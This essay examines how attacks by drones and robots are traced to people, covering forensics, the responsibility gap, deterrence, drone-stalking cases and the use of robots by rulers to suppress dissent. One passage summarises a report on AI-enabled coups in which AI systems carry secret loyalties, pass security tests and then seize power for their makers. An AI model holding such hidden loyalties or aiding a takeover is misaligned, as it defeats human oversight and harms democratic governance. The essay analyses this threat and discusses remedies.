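# Robots that cannot be traced to anyone: anonymity, attribution and accountability when machines are used to harass, kill or rule

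## How an act by a machine is traced to a person

Attribution means establishing which person, group or state is behind an act. For crimes, this has usually started from the offender's physical presence at the scene. Someone who attacks a neighbour may be seen by witnesses or cameras, and may leave blood, skin or fingerprints that a laboratory can compare with a suspect's. Police who arrive in time can arrest the attacker, who can then tell them who else was involved. Many crimes still go unsolved, but anyone who commits one in person risks being caught during the act or identified from evidence years later.

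A robot is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world, which covers drones, ground vehicles and humanoids. Its user can be in another street or another country while it acts. *The Coming Robot Crime Wave* (Sharkey, Goodman and Ross, 2010) warned that catching a robot does not catch the perpetrator. INTERPOL's *Framework for Responding to a Drone Incident* (2020), a guide for police forces, likewise reminds officers that the person to apprehend is the pilot, however threatening the drone looks. This warning has held up better than the paper's claim that robots leave no fingerprints or DNA, which is too strong. Somebody charged the drone's battery and fitted its propellers, and the INTERPOL guide lists fingerprints and DNA among the evidence a drone may carry.

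People who worry about untraceable robots have three uses in mind. In harassment, someone sends a machine to follow, watch or frighten a person, as a stalker did to the family in Autonomy Global's *Counter-UAS Technology*. In assassination, someone sends a machine to kill a chosen victim and is far away when it arrives. In tyranny, a government uses machines to put down its own people, so survivors have no faces to identify later.

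### From the machine to the sponsor

Investigators trace a machine to whoever is to blame for its use through a series of steps called the attribution chain, and they have to prove each step separately. The chain runs from the machine to its maker, its buyer, its operator (the person who launched, steered or programmed it for the act) and its sponsor (the person, organisation or state that ordered or paid for the act). One person can fill several of these roles. For example, a man who builds a drone and flies it at his ex-wife is its maker, buyer, operator and sponsor.

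Suppose a woman finds a small four-rotor drone in her flower bed the morning after a blast injured the man next door. The drone is damaged but mostly complete. Police first ask whether it caused the blast. Explosive residue on the frame would help answer that, and so would the flight log, a file in which many drones record their position, height and speed from moment to moment. If the log puts the drone over the neighbour's terrace at the minute of the blast, the link between the blast and the drone holds. In other cases this link can't be made at all. Estonian prosecutors closed a case in October 2026 because too little of the drone had survived to show where it came from, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026).

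A machine's casing and parts can help identify its maker. A factory-built drone carries a serial number, and the manufacturer may know which shop received it. Home-built machines are harder to trace because the motors, the battery and the autopilot (the small computer that keeps the drone stable and on course) may come from different suppliers, though the parts can have their own serial numbers. A serial number stored in software is not always reliable. Ruhr University Bochum's *Security Vulnerabilities Detected in Drones Made by DJI* describes flaws that let users change the serial number on several models from DJI, a large drone manufacturer. DJI fixed the flaws before the researchers published their findings in 2023.

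In the garden case, the serial number is genuine and leads to a shop two towns away, which has a record of payment with a student's card. The student cooperates, but she sold the drone last spring, for cash, to a man who answered her advertisement, and she never asked his name, so the serial number does not identify the culprit. A national register might have given police her name faster, but it would not have given them his. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which keeps the American register, says its lookup tool for police returns registration details only if a matching record exists, and that the tool neither identifies operators independently nor establishes what they intended.

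The operator link needs different evidence, showing that a particular person was at the controls on a particular night. Much of it lies outside the drone. *Who Watches the New Watchmen?* (2021), a paper on drone forensics, argues that examiners should treat the aircraft as one part of a system that also includes laptops, phones and antennas. According to INTERPOL, a controller may hold data that identifies its drone, and most drones come with a phone app that generally requires an email account. But police can search a controller or phone only once they have someone to take it from. In the garden case, the log helps them find that person because it also gives the launch point, a lay-by where a petrol station's camera recorded a van. The app on the van owner's phone contains a record of the flight.

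The operator may say that a stranger paid him. To identify the sponsor, investigators rely on payments, messages, testimony and motive, much as they would if the stranger had hired a man with a knife. When they suspect a state, they often rely on circumstantial evidence. German investigators inferred Russian involvement in a failed drone attack at Leipzig airport from the professional level of the engineering (i24NEWS, *Russia behind failed Leipzig airport drone attack, Germany says following investigation*, 2026). The International Institute for Strategic Studies (2026) attributes a drone campaign over Europe to Russia because it thinks hobbyists and mistaken witnesses cannot explain the overall pattern of sightings, though it grants that Russia was not responsible for every one. Such reasoning may persuade a government, but it leaves the accused state with deniability, the ability to reject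 blame without anyone showing that it is lying.

It is hard to say how often each link breaks in practice, partly because the United States, for one, has no central database of drone incidents. *Organizational and Socio-Technical Challenges in UAV Incidents* (Grispos, Doctor and colleagues, 2026) reports this complaint and others from a discussion of drone attacks among fourteen American specialists. They said that operators throw drones away after use and that many $50 models record no flight data. People can also assemble drones from open designs and printed parts, which leaves no purchase history for the modifications, and a recovered drone can pass through so many hands that no useful fingerprints remain. The researchers took down these recollections by hand in a single session, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Better training in handling evidence could fix the fingerprint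 problem.

### What autonomy takes away

The garden drone had a pilot at the controls, but it could have flown without one. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person steering it at the time, and it comes in degrees. *URANUS* (2022), a paper on tracking drones by their radio signals, lists the ways an attacker might control one: with a wireless controller, over the mobile phone network, or by loading a route in advance. A machine that picks its own path or target is more autonomous than one that follows a preloaded route.

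A pilot who steers by radio leaves investigators the most to work with, because the radio link connects the aircraft to a controller on the ground. According to *Securing your Airspace* (2021), a paper on drone detection, radio sensing is the only method that can locate the controller as well as the aircraft. Some drones also broadcast the pilot's position, and the Bochum team showed that DJI's models did so without encryption, so almost anyone could read it. A pilot who steers over the phone network needs a SIM card, which may lead to a subscriber. The drone's flight path can also reveal where the pilot is. For *Can the Operator of a Drone Be Located*, researchers at Ben-Gurion University trained a neural network to predict the pilot's location from that path alone, and it reached 73 per cent accuracy, though only in a simulator.

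Most of this depends on somebody listening or watching during the flight, and nobody does that over an ordinary garden. Human piloting is still the norm, though, even in war. Choussat (2026) noted in July that people directly steer most of the small attack drones in Ukraine, by radio or cable. A radio receiver cannot pick up commands sent by cable, but the cable itself leads back towards the operator.

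A drone flying a programmed route needs no live link to its operator, who can leave before it reaches the victim, and there may be no control signal for anyone to locate. Investigators can still look for the flight plan stored on the drone. In *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV*, Kumar and Kothari (2023) sent a custom-built drone on a mock spying flight at their institute in Kanpur, India, intercepted it, and examined it as a police laboratory would. They found no fingerprints or biological traces on the outside, but the autopilot's memory still held the whole mission: the launch point, the turning points, and the spots where the drone was to hover and take pictures. A memory card held the log of the actual flight, which covered 295 metres in 2 minutes and 26 seconds. The log also showed that the drone had stood switched on for about eight minutes before the mission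 began, which could help police choose which camera footage to watch.

Kumar and Kothari also estimated how far away the launch point could have been from the state of the battery, a method they recommend when the log is corrupt or an operator has turned logging off. From the voltage they worked out that the drone had used 23.34 watt-hours. Its four motors drew 94 watts each at an average speed of 2 metres per second, and its radio module drew 5 watts, for a total of 381 watts. The flying time was therefore at most

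23.34 × 3600 / 381 ≈ 220.5 seconds,

which at 2 metres per second comes to 441 metres. Wind and wear would shorten that, so police could draw a circle of 441 metres around the drone and look for the launch point inside it.

The test conditions favoured the investigators. The drone came down intact, logging was on, and anyone with a USB cable and free software could access the autopilot. Even so, the investigators recovered only a place and a time. To identify a person, police would still need camera footage, a witness or a phone record from near the launch point.

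A machine that chooses its own path or target holds less evidence of its operator's plan. Its memory may contain only a search area and a description of what to look for, with no route from launch point to victim. Its movements no longer reflect where a pilot stood or how a pilot flies. The specialists whom Grispos and colleagues questioned expected autonomy to hide operators' behaviour, though they did not explain how. Weapons that work without a data link may also leave no operator logs or video to examine (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

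On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Operators had directed it towards the place, but software on board picked the target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that investigators found no antenna in the wreckage and no link to a human operator. They found a small Nvidia computer of a type that hobbyists buy for a few hundred dollars. Its object-recognition code was unencrypted and still readable, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). The code is good evidence of what the drone was built to hit, but it does not identify the person who launched it. If the code had been encrypted, investigators might not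 have been able to read it.

Autonomy makes an attack harder to trace almost entirely by weakening the link between the machine and its operator. A drone that steers itself still came from somewhere, and somebody still carried it to the launch point and had a reason to want the victim hurt. It may even need additional parts and software, each with a supplier.

### Anonymity and the responsibility gap

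Much of the philosophical and legal writing about armed robots concerns the responsibility gap, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. The gap arises when people know who sent a machine but cannot agree that anyone is to blame for what it did. This is a different problem from anonymity, which means that nobody knows who sent the machine.

In the classic example, from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Neither its programmers nor the officer who ordered the mission chose that target, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold the machine itself responsible. Sparrow argues that the more autonomous such a machine is, the less fair it is to blame anyone else for what it does. He concludes that armies should not use it, because a just war requires that someone can be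 held responsible for each death. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) reaches a similar view on legal grounds. Commanders are responsible for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it, and a machine whose choices nobody could foresee does not fit that test.

Gaeta (2024) disagrees in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*. She argues that an attack is always the act of the person who uses the weapon, even when it hits something the user did not intend, and that it is also an act of the state whose forces use it. This identifies whose act it was, but for many war crimes a court would still have to find that the user meant it, so part of the gap remains. The dispute has since moved on to drones that attack in groups, the subject of the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?*.

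All of this assumes a known army and chain of command, which the police in the garden don't have. Once they find the man with the van, very little is left to work out about who is responsible, because he meant to hurt the neighbour and the drone did what he wanted. Human Rights Watch itself allows that people who deliberately misuse an autonomous weapon to commit a crime could be directly responsible. For harassment and murder, the main difficulty is anonymity. Tyranny is less clear-cut, since a government might admit that a machine was its own and blame the software for the killing.

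### Machines without an owner to question

A robot is "unowned" if police cannot trace it to an owner who can explain what it did. It would usually still have an owner in law, so the word describes a break in the attribution chain, not a legal status. Some robots are unowned because nobody ever registered them. *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, treats failure to register as expected of malicious operators and lists locating them as an open problem. Other robots had an owner who abandoned them, perhaps straight after the act.

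Tracing a stolen robot leads police to the victim of the theft. A robot that an intruder has taken over remotely may be a worse problem, because its registered keeper, the person listed as answerable for it, may have no theft to report. Sharkey and his co-authors feared that criminals would take over armed police robots this way, because they already hijack computers and wireless control gives them more openings. The serial number, receipt and register can then all be correct and agree with one another, yet identify someone who had no part in the act.

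## The case that untraceable robots will make private violence easier

Most people who hate a neighbour or a former partner never attack them, partly because they fear arrest. Since 2010, several writers have argued that robots will weaken this fear. They say that if police cannot trace a robot to the person who sent it, people can hurt each other at little risk to themselves, and some who would never attack anyone in person will use a robot to do it.

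### The forecasts

In *The Coming Robot Crime Wave*, Sharkey, Goodman and Ross treated robots as a problem in crime prevention. They started from the idea that crime rises and falls with temptation and opportunity, and they thought robots would provide both because the rewards were high, the machines were getting easier to obtain, and the risk of arrest was falling. By their account, building a robot cost 80 per cent less in 2010 than it had twenty years before. Criminals can also build more crudely than manufacturers, because a disposable robot need not be safe or sturdy. They expected people to use such robots for purposes including voyeurism, bullying, assault, vandalism and vigilante attacks.

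Much of their case rests on a comparison with the internet. Anonymity online, they wrote, seems to have drawn in people who would not otherwise have been so antisocial, including teenagers in their bedrooms, and they predicted similar "garden shed" robot criminals. If they are right, anonymity creates new offenders as well as protecting existing ones, which is the most worrying part of the argument. But the comparison is loose, because a hacker can copy a program for nothing and send it to a million victims, while someone using a robot has to buy it, charge it and get it to one victim's house.

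The example given of a home-made armed robot did not involve anonymity. In 2008 a bar owner in Atlanta built a 300-pound machine with a water cannon and used it to drive drug dealers and vagrants away from his premises. He stood on a street corner with the controller, so it was no secret who was responsible.

In her 2012 essay "Invisible Threats", the Harvard law professor Gabriella Blum imagined a machine that leaves no trace. The legal commentator Benjamin Wittes reprinted the essay's opening in *Gabriella Blum on Spiders and "Invisible Threats"* (2012). In it, the reader finds a spider in the shower. It may be a real spider, or a $49.95 toy through which a neighbour who dislikes the reader's noisy dog is watching from a sports bar. Or a business competitor may have sent it to kill. In that version, the spider confirms the victim's identity, delivers a poison that no laboratory can detect,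 and leaves under the bedroom door. The competitor, on holiday in Provence, then makes it destroy itself.

Blum's argument depends on three features of new weapons: proliferation, remoteness and concealment. Proliferation means that ordinary people can get them, so police have many more suspects. Remoteness lets the killer be far away and have an alibi. Concealment gives the victim no warning and may leave police with no machine to examine. The scenario needs all three. Without concealment, police would have the robot spider from the bathroom floor and could start looking for its maker. They would also have only a handful of governments and companies to suspect if ordinary people couldn't get such weapons.

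Blum calls the result "perfect weapons" and concludes that everyone becomes both vulnerable and menacing to everyone else. The Hoover Institution, which published the essay, describes its subject as harm done from great distances "with little accountability". In remarks reported by Harvard Law School, Blum said that if anyone could kill anyone anywhere without getting caught, it would essentially be the end of civilisation as we know it.

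In *The Future of Violence* (2015), Wittes and Blum ask how to govern a world in which "anyone can attack anyone from anywhere". Their concern is an old justification for the state, that people give up some liberty to a government in return for its protection. If it can no longer protect them, they have less reason to accept its authority. The book also covers engineered diseases and computer attacks, so robots are only part of its argument. But Wittes and Blum meant the spider seriously. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay adapted from the book (2015), they wrote that such scenarios were neither especially improbable nor particularly futuristic.

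In a 2013 talk, the novelist Daniel Suarez described how this anonymity would come about. He pointed out that jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, which gives designers a reason to build drones that find their own way, ignore outside signals and send very few of their own. The lack of radio signals also makes such drones harder to trace to an operator. Suarez expected industrial spies to steal good designs, factories in many countries to copy them, and a grey market to spread the copies. Investigators examining the wreckage after an attack would then find a common model that many factories could have made and almost anyone could have bought.

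Suarez called the outcome "anonymous war". He thought criminal organisations, companies and powerful individuals could wage it, as well as small states, and that it would damage democracy. He also argued that people in rich countries would be easier targets, because their phones and social media accounts reveal where they go and whom they meet. He did not mention that the same records also expose attackers.

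### What anonymity does to the threat of punishment

Deterrence is the prevention of crime by the threat of punishment. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the research agency of the US Justice Department, describes it as a theory of choice in which people weigh the benefits of a crime against its costs. Part of the cost is the expected punishment:

expected punishment = chance of identification × chance of conviction once identified × length of sentence

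Suppose that police identify six in ten of the people who kill in person, that courts convict seven in ten of those, and that the sentence is 20 years. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any data. The expected punishment is

0.6 × 0.7 × 20 = 8.4 years.

Now suppose that killers use robots, and that police identify only one in ten. The expected punishment falls to

0.1 × 0.7 × 20 = 1.4 years.

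To bring it back to 8.4 years, legislators would have to set a sentence of

8.4 / (0.1 × 0.7) = 120 years,

which nobody can serve. If the killer has 50 years left to live, imprisonment for life restores only 0.1 × 0.7 × 50 = 3.5 years. Better prosecution does not help much either, since even if courts convicted every suspect the figure would be 0.1 × 1 × 20 = 2 years. Only a higher chance of identification can undo the damage.

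The formula may understate the problem. It implies that a government can make up for halving the chance of punishment by doubling the sentence, and the evidence is against this. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews several decades of research and concludes that the certainty of being caught is the main deterrent, and the severity of the punishment matters less. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending barely changed when young people turned eighteen and faced heavier penalties in adult courts. California's "three strikes" law did have some effect, with arrest rates about 20 per cent lower among people whose next serious conviction would bring 25 years or more, but the cost of the imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. By contrast, in a randomised trial, the imminent threat of a short jail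 term was enough to make people pay overdue fines.

Nagin infers from such studies that lengthening an already long sentence deters few additional crimes, and possibly none. If so, a 120-year sentence would not replace the lost deterrence, even for an offender who could live to serve it.

Nagin also discusses consequences of being caught that the formula leaves out. People who are arrested can lose the respect of friends and family, and often their jobs, whatever sentence follows. For many people these losses are worse than the legal penalty, and an unidentified attacker escapes them too. This matters a lot for harassment, where prison terms are short and the shame of exposure may be most of the punishment. Prison also prevents some crimes by confining offenders, but an attacker who is never identified remains free to attack again.

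Robots could also weaken the deterrent effect of police presence. Nagin mainly advises governments to hire more officers or put them where crimes happen, since the sight of an officer can be enough to stop a crime. An officer outside the victim's house cannot have that effect on somebody controlling a robot from home with a tablet.

This reasoning may not carry over to robots. The studies that Nagin relies on concern thefts, gun crimes and unpaid fines, and none measured how people behave with a machine that hides them. People also respond to the risk they believe they run, which may differ from the real one, so a skilled forensic laboratory will not deter someone who wrongly thinks a drone is anonymous. A man in a rage at his former wife may not weigh the risk at all. Most importantly, the argument depends on the fall from 0.6 to 0.1, which is an assumption. Harassment is the best place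 to test it, because drones have been common there for years.

### Harassment, spying and intimidation

In the late summer of 2020, a drone began watching a family on an isolated farm in Rockingham County, Virginia. It flew low enough to see into the house and once tried to land on the porch. The police told the mother they could do little, according to The Harrisonburg Citizen's *What happens when a drone stalks you?*, and the flights stopped after a few months. They resumed in June 2024, up to five times a day. The drone followed her through her orchard, came within 20 feet of her and hovered outside the windows until the family covered them with sheets. She painted a sign telling its pilot to stop, and threw rocks and a hammer. The police at first told her again that they could do little, and added that federal law forbade her to bring the drone down.

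Her partner found the first lead when the drone was overhead and he tried to join its Wi-Fi network on his phone. The network's name contained the drone's Remote ID number. Remote ID is a radio broadcast of a drone's identity and position during flight, and the number can lead police to a serial number and sometimes an owner. A friend of the woman worked with an association of emergency services that use drones. Through his colleague's contacts, the state police offered the county a detection tower that could record the drone's flights and where it took off.

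The tower began detecting the drone on 4 August. On 23 August deputies searched the home of a man who lived less than a mile away, and the flight data on his drone matched the tower's. He pleaded guilty to six of eight charges and received a fully suspended two-year sentence with a year of supervised probation. The woman could remember meeting him only once, when he came to service her chimney in September 2020. Police never confirmed who had flown the drone that year.

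This case gives the forecasters some support despite the guilty plea. Police made no progress in 2020, and in 2024 they needed a quick-thinking partner, a well-connected friend and borrowed equipment. Charles Werner, who runs the drone association, doubted that they would have solved the case by the time of the plea without the tower. He said a man who looks through windows in person has to stand near them, whereas a drone lets him do it anonymously. But the culprit was a neighbour whose drone broadcast its own number, and he kept flying it over the farm after it had circled the tower several times.

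Other operators have been easier to find because they stood close by. On the evening of 16 July 2026, police in the Italian province of South Tyrol found a man hiding in the fields around his former partner's home and watching her with a drone (LaPresse, *Stalker spiava la ex con un drone*, 2026). She had reported him several times, he already had a formal police warning for harassing her, and she had filed a new complaint that same evening. The officers seized the drone, two smartphones and a tablet. In northern Virginia in 2021, an eighteen-year-old saw a drone at her bedroom window and a man nearby holding its controller. He ran away. She could not give police his name, and they were still looking for him when Nelson (2021) described the case in *Peeping Tom Uses Drone to Look in Woman's Bedroom Window*.

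Some operators give themselves away. In 2019 a man in Salem, Virginia, spent nearly ten minutes flying an unregistered drone at firefighters inside their station. He lost contact with it when a firefighter closed the doors, and it crashed. According to Firehouse's *Drone Pilot Sentenced for Buzzing VA Fire Station* (2022), he went to the police later that day to ask for the drone back and said a friend had been flying it. A judge gave him two years of probation.

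Many of these cases involve former partners, whose victims can often guess who is responsible. A Welsh court jailed a man for 16 weeks for using a drone to spy on his former girlfriend at the house she had moved into with a friend (DroneXL's *Man who used drone to spy on ex-girlfriend jailed* (2020)). A drone lets such a man keep his distance, but his victim still knows that he has a reason to watch her. Strangers and slight acquaintances are harder to find, as the Virginia farm case shows.

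Reports like these probably make investigators look better than they are, because news outlets usually cover arrests but not drones that remain unexplained. One exception is 6abc's *Residents, police raise concerns about recurring drone sightings* (August 2026), which covered a neighbourhood in Chester County, Pennsylvania, where drones kept returning over people's homes and residents were still looking for an explanation.

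Lawyers who have thought about such cases are pessimistic. Jackman and Hooper (2025), in *Techno-legal geographies*, gathered twenty of them in three discussion groups between September 2022 and March 2023 and asked how they would handle incidents from the news, including one in which a man used a drone to monitor his ex-partner. The lawyers repeatedly raised what they called "remote actor problems": identifying the drone, connecting it to an operator, and showing what the operator intended. A register would help only if the operator had registered. Those who specialised in domestic violence feared that even a long history of flights might not meet the criminal standard for harassment. Some thought that uneven access to drone forensics might be one reason British prosecutors do not pursue drone cases. However, these were opinions about press reports, and the lawyers were not required to know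 anything about drones beforehand.

### What the police figures can tell us

No figure from 2025 or 2026 shows how much harassment involves drones, or how often police find the operator. The available numbers count other things. Police Scotland's *Freedom of Information Response* (2025) is among the more detailed:

| Period | Drone incidents | Marked as crimes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 to March 2019 | 714 | 56 | 7.8% |
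| 2021/22 | 2,636 | 76 | 2.9% |
| 2024/25 | 2,105 | 41 | 1.9% |
| April 2018 to October 2025 | 14,087 | 551 | 3.9% |

Reports of drone incidents tripled after the first year and then levelled off, while the share that police marked as crimes fell. That doesn't look like a wave of drone crime, but the figures cover everything from flights near airports to cameras over gardens, and they don't show which crimes led to a suspect. The share could be low because most flights were harmless, or because police could not learn enough to tell.

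The New York figure is much larger but no more informative. The city's police log about 23,000 illegal drone flights a month, according to *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post about a September 2026 report by the Police Executive Research Forum, an American policing think tank. New York forbids most take-offs and landings, so police may count a tourist filming the skyline the same way as a stalker.

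Referrals to the British charity Refuge for abuse through technology rose by 62 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to the Mayor of London, but this figure covers everything from faked sexual images to online harassment and does not count abuse with drones separately. Jackman and Hooper note that empirical research on domestic violence has largely left out drones.

Few reports of ordinary stalking lead to a charge, so untraceable robots would have little deterrence to remove. Dorset Police, in south-west England, received 7,030 reports of stalking and harassment in 2025. It charged a suspect in 262 of them and summoned one to court in another 90, or 5 per cent in total. Some of the cases may still be open, but the share is far below the six in ten of the worked example, and some of those charged or summoned may not be convicted. Anonymity can't be the main reason, since most stalking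 victims know who is stalking them. More cases seem to fail for other reasons, such as weak evidence.

Stalkers already face so little legal threat that drones cannot reduce it much. But a victim who sees only a drone cannot name her stalker to his family, move away from him, or ask the police to warn him, which the woman in South Tyrol was able to do. She also has to wonder whether anyone she meets is the person flying it.

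### Killing, and how the forecasts have fared

The best-known cases of robots being used to kill chosen victims are political. In 2020 somebody killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the leading scientist in Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly with a remote-controlled machine gun. *How Easy Is it to Build a Robot Assassin?* (Weaver, 2020) discusses this killing alongside a possible attempt to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with small drones in 2018. Using a robot did not keep suspicion away from the likely sponsor of the Iranian killing. Within days Weaver, a computer security researcher, wrote that it was "almost certainly Israel". Few countries had both the motive and the means. In a private killing, a business competitor or a former husband might also be one of very few suspects, but police would not usually put the resources of an intelligence service into investigating them.

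In the closest private case in these sources, Jackman and Hooper report, a man in the United States who was already under a domestic violence protective order dropped explosives from an unregistered drone to terrorise his former girlfriend, and in 2020 a court sentenced him to five years. Failing to register the drone did not keep him from being identified, and it gave prosecutors an additional charge.

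Sharkey, Goodman and Ross were right that cheap flying cameras would attract voyeurs and bullies, which they did within about ten years. Weaver was roughly right about equipment. He predicted that ready-made computers for small autonomous robots would be on sale within five years, because farmers and fire services would want them too. The Zaporizhzhia drone, which had a hobbyist computer and no antenna, fits both his prediction and Suarez's, but an army sent it. The record contains no case of a company or rich individual waging anonymous war, as Suarez predicted they would.

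No wave of private killings by robot has arrived. Sharkey and his co-authors might reply that successful crimes are invisible. They made this point about remote-controlled submarines, which smugglers had built to carry drugs. The authorities had never seized one, so there could be none at sea or hundreds. The reply works for smuggling and secret filming but less well for murder, because a body with blast injuries gets attention even when nobody can say who was responsible. In September 2026, the American police chiefs' forum was still presenting malicious drones as a danger to prepare for, and its director warned against another "failure of imagination" like the one before the attacks of 11 September 2001. But Sharkey and his co-authors had written in 2010 that the wave might be ten years away, or twenty or more.

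Blum's forecast has come true only in part. Drones have clearly proliferated. They can be flown remotely, but most of the harassers whom police found were within a mile of their victims. Concealment is still missing. People could see the ordinary drones used in these cases, and the woman on the farm could hear hers, though only once it was overhead. Someone who wants to frighten a victim may not mind this, but an assassin or a secret observer would. Blum cited "uncertain estimates" that insect-sized drones would be in operation by 2030, and that date has not yet arrived.

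## The case that robots help governments rule by force

A government that wants to crush a protest need not fear arrest by its own police, but it needs many people to carry out the violence, and they may refuse, talk to journalists or later testify in court. Critics of armed robots argue that machines remove these restraints, and they often treat three separate claims as one: that robots will carry out orders soldiers would refuse, that citizens cannot hold anyone to account for force used by a machine they cannot identify, and that governments will use robots to kill their critics and then deny it. The first claim does not depend on anonymity, since a robot could be just as obedient with an identification number painted on it.

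### Soldiers who might refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They needed an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Rulers know that their forces can refuse, so they have to keep soldiers and police on their side and avoid giving orders they might disobey.

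In his 2013 talk, Daniel Suarez traced this dependence to gunpowder. Around 1400, he said, armour and castles were so expensive that the few who could afford them dominated everyone else. Gunpowder made both obsolete, and the number of soldiers came to matter more than who they were. Rulers who needed large armies had to rely on more of their people, and began to share power with them. Suarez feared that robots would reverse this trend, because a ruler with enough of them could fight with very few people.

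This history is oversimplified, because Napoleon and Stalin had mass armies too. A ruler who needs many soldiers does not always give them a say in government. The history is also hard to reconcile with Suarez's other prediction, that copied drones would spread to criminals and private companies. Castles concentrated power because few people could build them. If almost anyone can buy an armed drone, a government may find its people harder to dominate. Robots favour the ruler only if controlling a whole city with them takes a state's resources. That is plausible, since it requires thousands of machines and constant repairs.

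*Near-Term Risk* (2013), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, responded to Suarez's talk and added the point about mutiny. The post argued that it was inconceivable that American soldiers would suddenly follow a leader who wanted to murder all his opponents, because he would have to win them over first. He would not have to win over drones, and he might also be able to build an army of them faster and more cheaply than he could raise a human one, since soldiers take 18 years to grow up and must then be paid.

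Christof Heyns, then the UN investigator on unlawful killings, warned in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that states could use lethal autonomous robots to suppress domestic enemies, terrorise the population, break up demonstrations and fight "wars" against drugs. He also repeated earlier writers' observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that an order to fire on a crowd needs the cooperation of ten officers, and that each has a one in ten chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is

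0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If robots reduce the number of officers to two, the chance rises to

0.9² = 0.81.

These figures are only illustrative, and real officers watch each other. One refusal can encourage others, while fear of being the only one to refuse can keep a whole unit obeying orders.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, takes the argument furthest. It concerns future AI systems that outperform people at most work, including planning, administration and fighting. The report describes three routes to a coup. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalty to themselves into the systems, so that military robots pass every security test and then seize power for them once in service. Or a few insiders could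 keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to design weapons and plan a takeover. The researchers think a tiny group, or even one person, could succeed this way in an established democracy.

Secret loyalty is also a problem of attribution. If robots with hidden instructions surrounded a parliament, investigators could use their serial numbers to trace them to the army, but the generals might not have known about the instructions. To find the sponsor, investigators would have to work out who had altered the software, perhaps years earlier, and the sponsor might take power before they did.

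This is still a forecast. People steer most armed drones, even in war, and a pilot can refuse an order just as a rifleman can. But a pilot is further from the victims, and Heyns cites military experts who believe killing generally becomes easier with distance. A commander with remote-controlled machines might also need fewer people and could choose those most willing to obey.

The usual objection is that robots also depend on people. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that autonomous drones would be expensive to build and maintain, so thousands of people would have to work on them, but accepted that factories might eventually produce drones faster than an army could replace its soldiers. Someone replied that hobbyists had already built autonomous paintball guns on small budgets.

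The number of workers may matter less than when they find out what they are helping to do. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd knows what the order means, but a mechanic who changes a drone's battery on Monday does not know whom it will kill on Friday, and the programmer may have left the company years before. Technicians who find out later can stop work, and machines that nobody charges, repairs or supplies with ammunition soon become useless. This gives technicians real power over a ruler who has to hold down a country for years, but very little power to stop a coup that is over in a weekend.

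Another commenter noted that soldiers also commit atrocities that nobody ordered. A drone will not torture a prisoner out of boredom or cut off ears as trophies. Heyns likewise accepted that robots would typically not act out of revenge, panic or spite, and would not torture people unless programmed to. This is a serious point in the robots' favour, though it mostly concerns armies that their commanders do not control. Robots would prevent some crimes that commanders do not want, but they would also enable crimes that soldiers would refuse to commit. Under a tyrant, they are likely to enable more crime than they prevent, because the worst orders come from the top. One participant in the discussion added that soldiers find it harder to treat their own countrymen as an enemy, which makes human troops a better safeguard at home than abroad.

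Labelling robots would not prevent any of this. If every robot in the square carried a number and broadcast its identity, the protesters would know whose machines were shooting at them, but the ruler would still need only two officers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accordingly propose remedies that address control. They want developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, examine systems for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most capable ones. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers, so that no single company could subvert a whole army.

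The LessWrong post also mentioned a very different remedy, letting citizens 3D-print comparable weapons to balance the government's power. That would arm stalkers and private assassins too.

### Force without a name

People injured by the police can complain, sue for damages or press for a prosecution. They may be able to sue the police force without knowing which officer was involved, but nobody can discipline or prosecute the officer without knowing who it was. Officers' anonymity became a national dispute in the United States in 2025, when federal immigration agents made arrests in masks and without visible identification.

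California responded with two laws. The No Secret Police Act banned most police officers from covering their faces, and the No Vigilantes Act required them to show identification. According to KQED's *California's ban on masked immigration agents struck down by federal appeals court*, Democrats passed the second law to rein in federal officers. It applied to federal officers out of uniform, with narrow exceptions, and the state could prosecute those who disobeyed (court ruling quoted in Volokh, 2026, *California Law Generally Requiring Federal Law Enforcement Officers to Display ID...*). The Trump administration said it would not comply and argued that the laws could expose agents to harassment and violence.

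In February 2026 Judge Christina Snyder blocked California's mask ban because it did not apply to the state's own police and so probably discriminated against federal officers. She found the identification rules likely to be lawful, according to Bloomberg Government's *ICE Can Wear Masks In State, Judge Rules* (2026). In April a federal appeals court also blocked the identification requirement for federal officers. California's lawyer had asked the judges to consider the danger from unidentified masked agents with military-grade weapons, but Judge Mark Bennett wrote, "We decline to do so," according to the Miami Herald (2026). The appeals court ruled against the state again in October, as Bilyk (2026) reported in *CA can't prosecute ICE agents who don't wear visible badges*. In November Snyder permanently barred California from enforcing either law against federal agents (Velie, 2026, *Judge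 bars California from unmasking ICE agents*).

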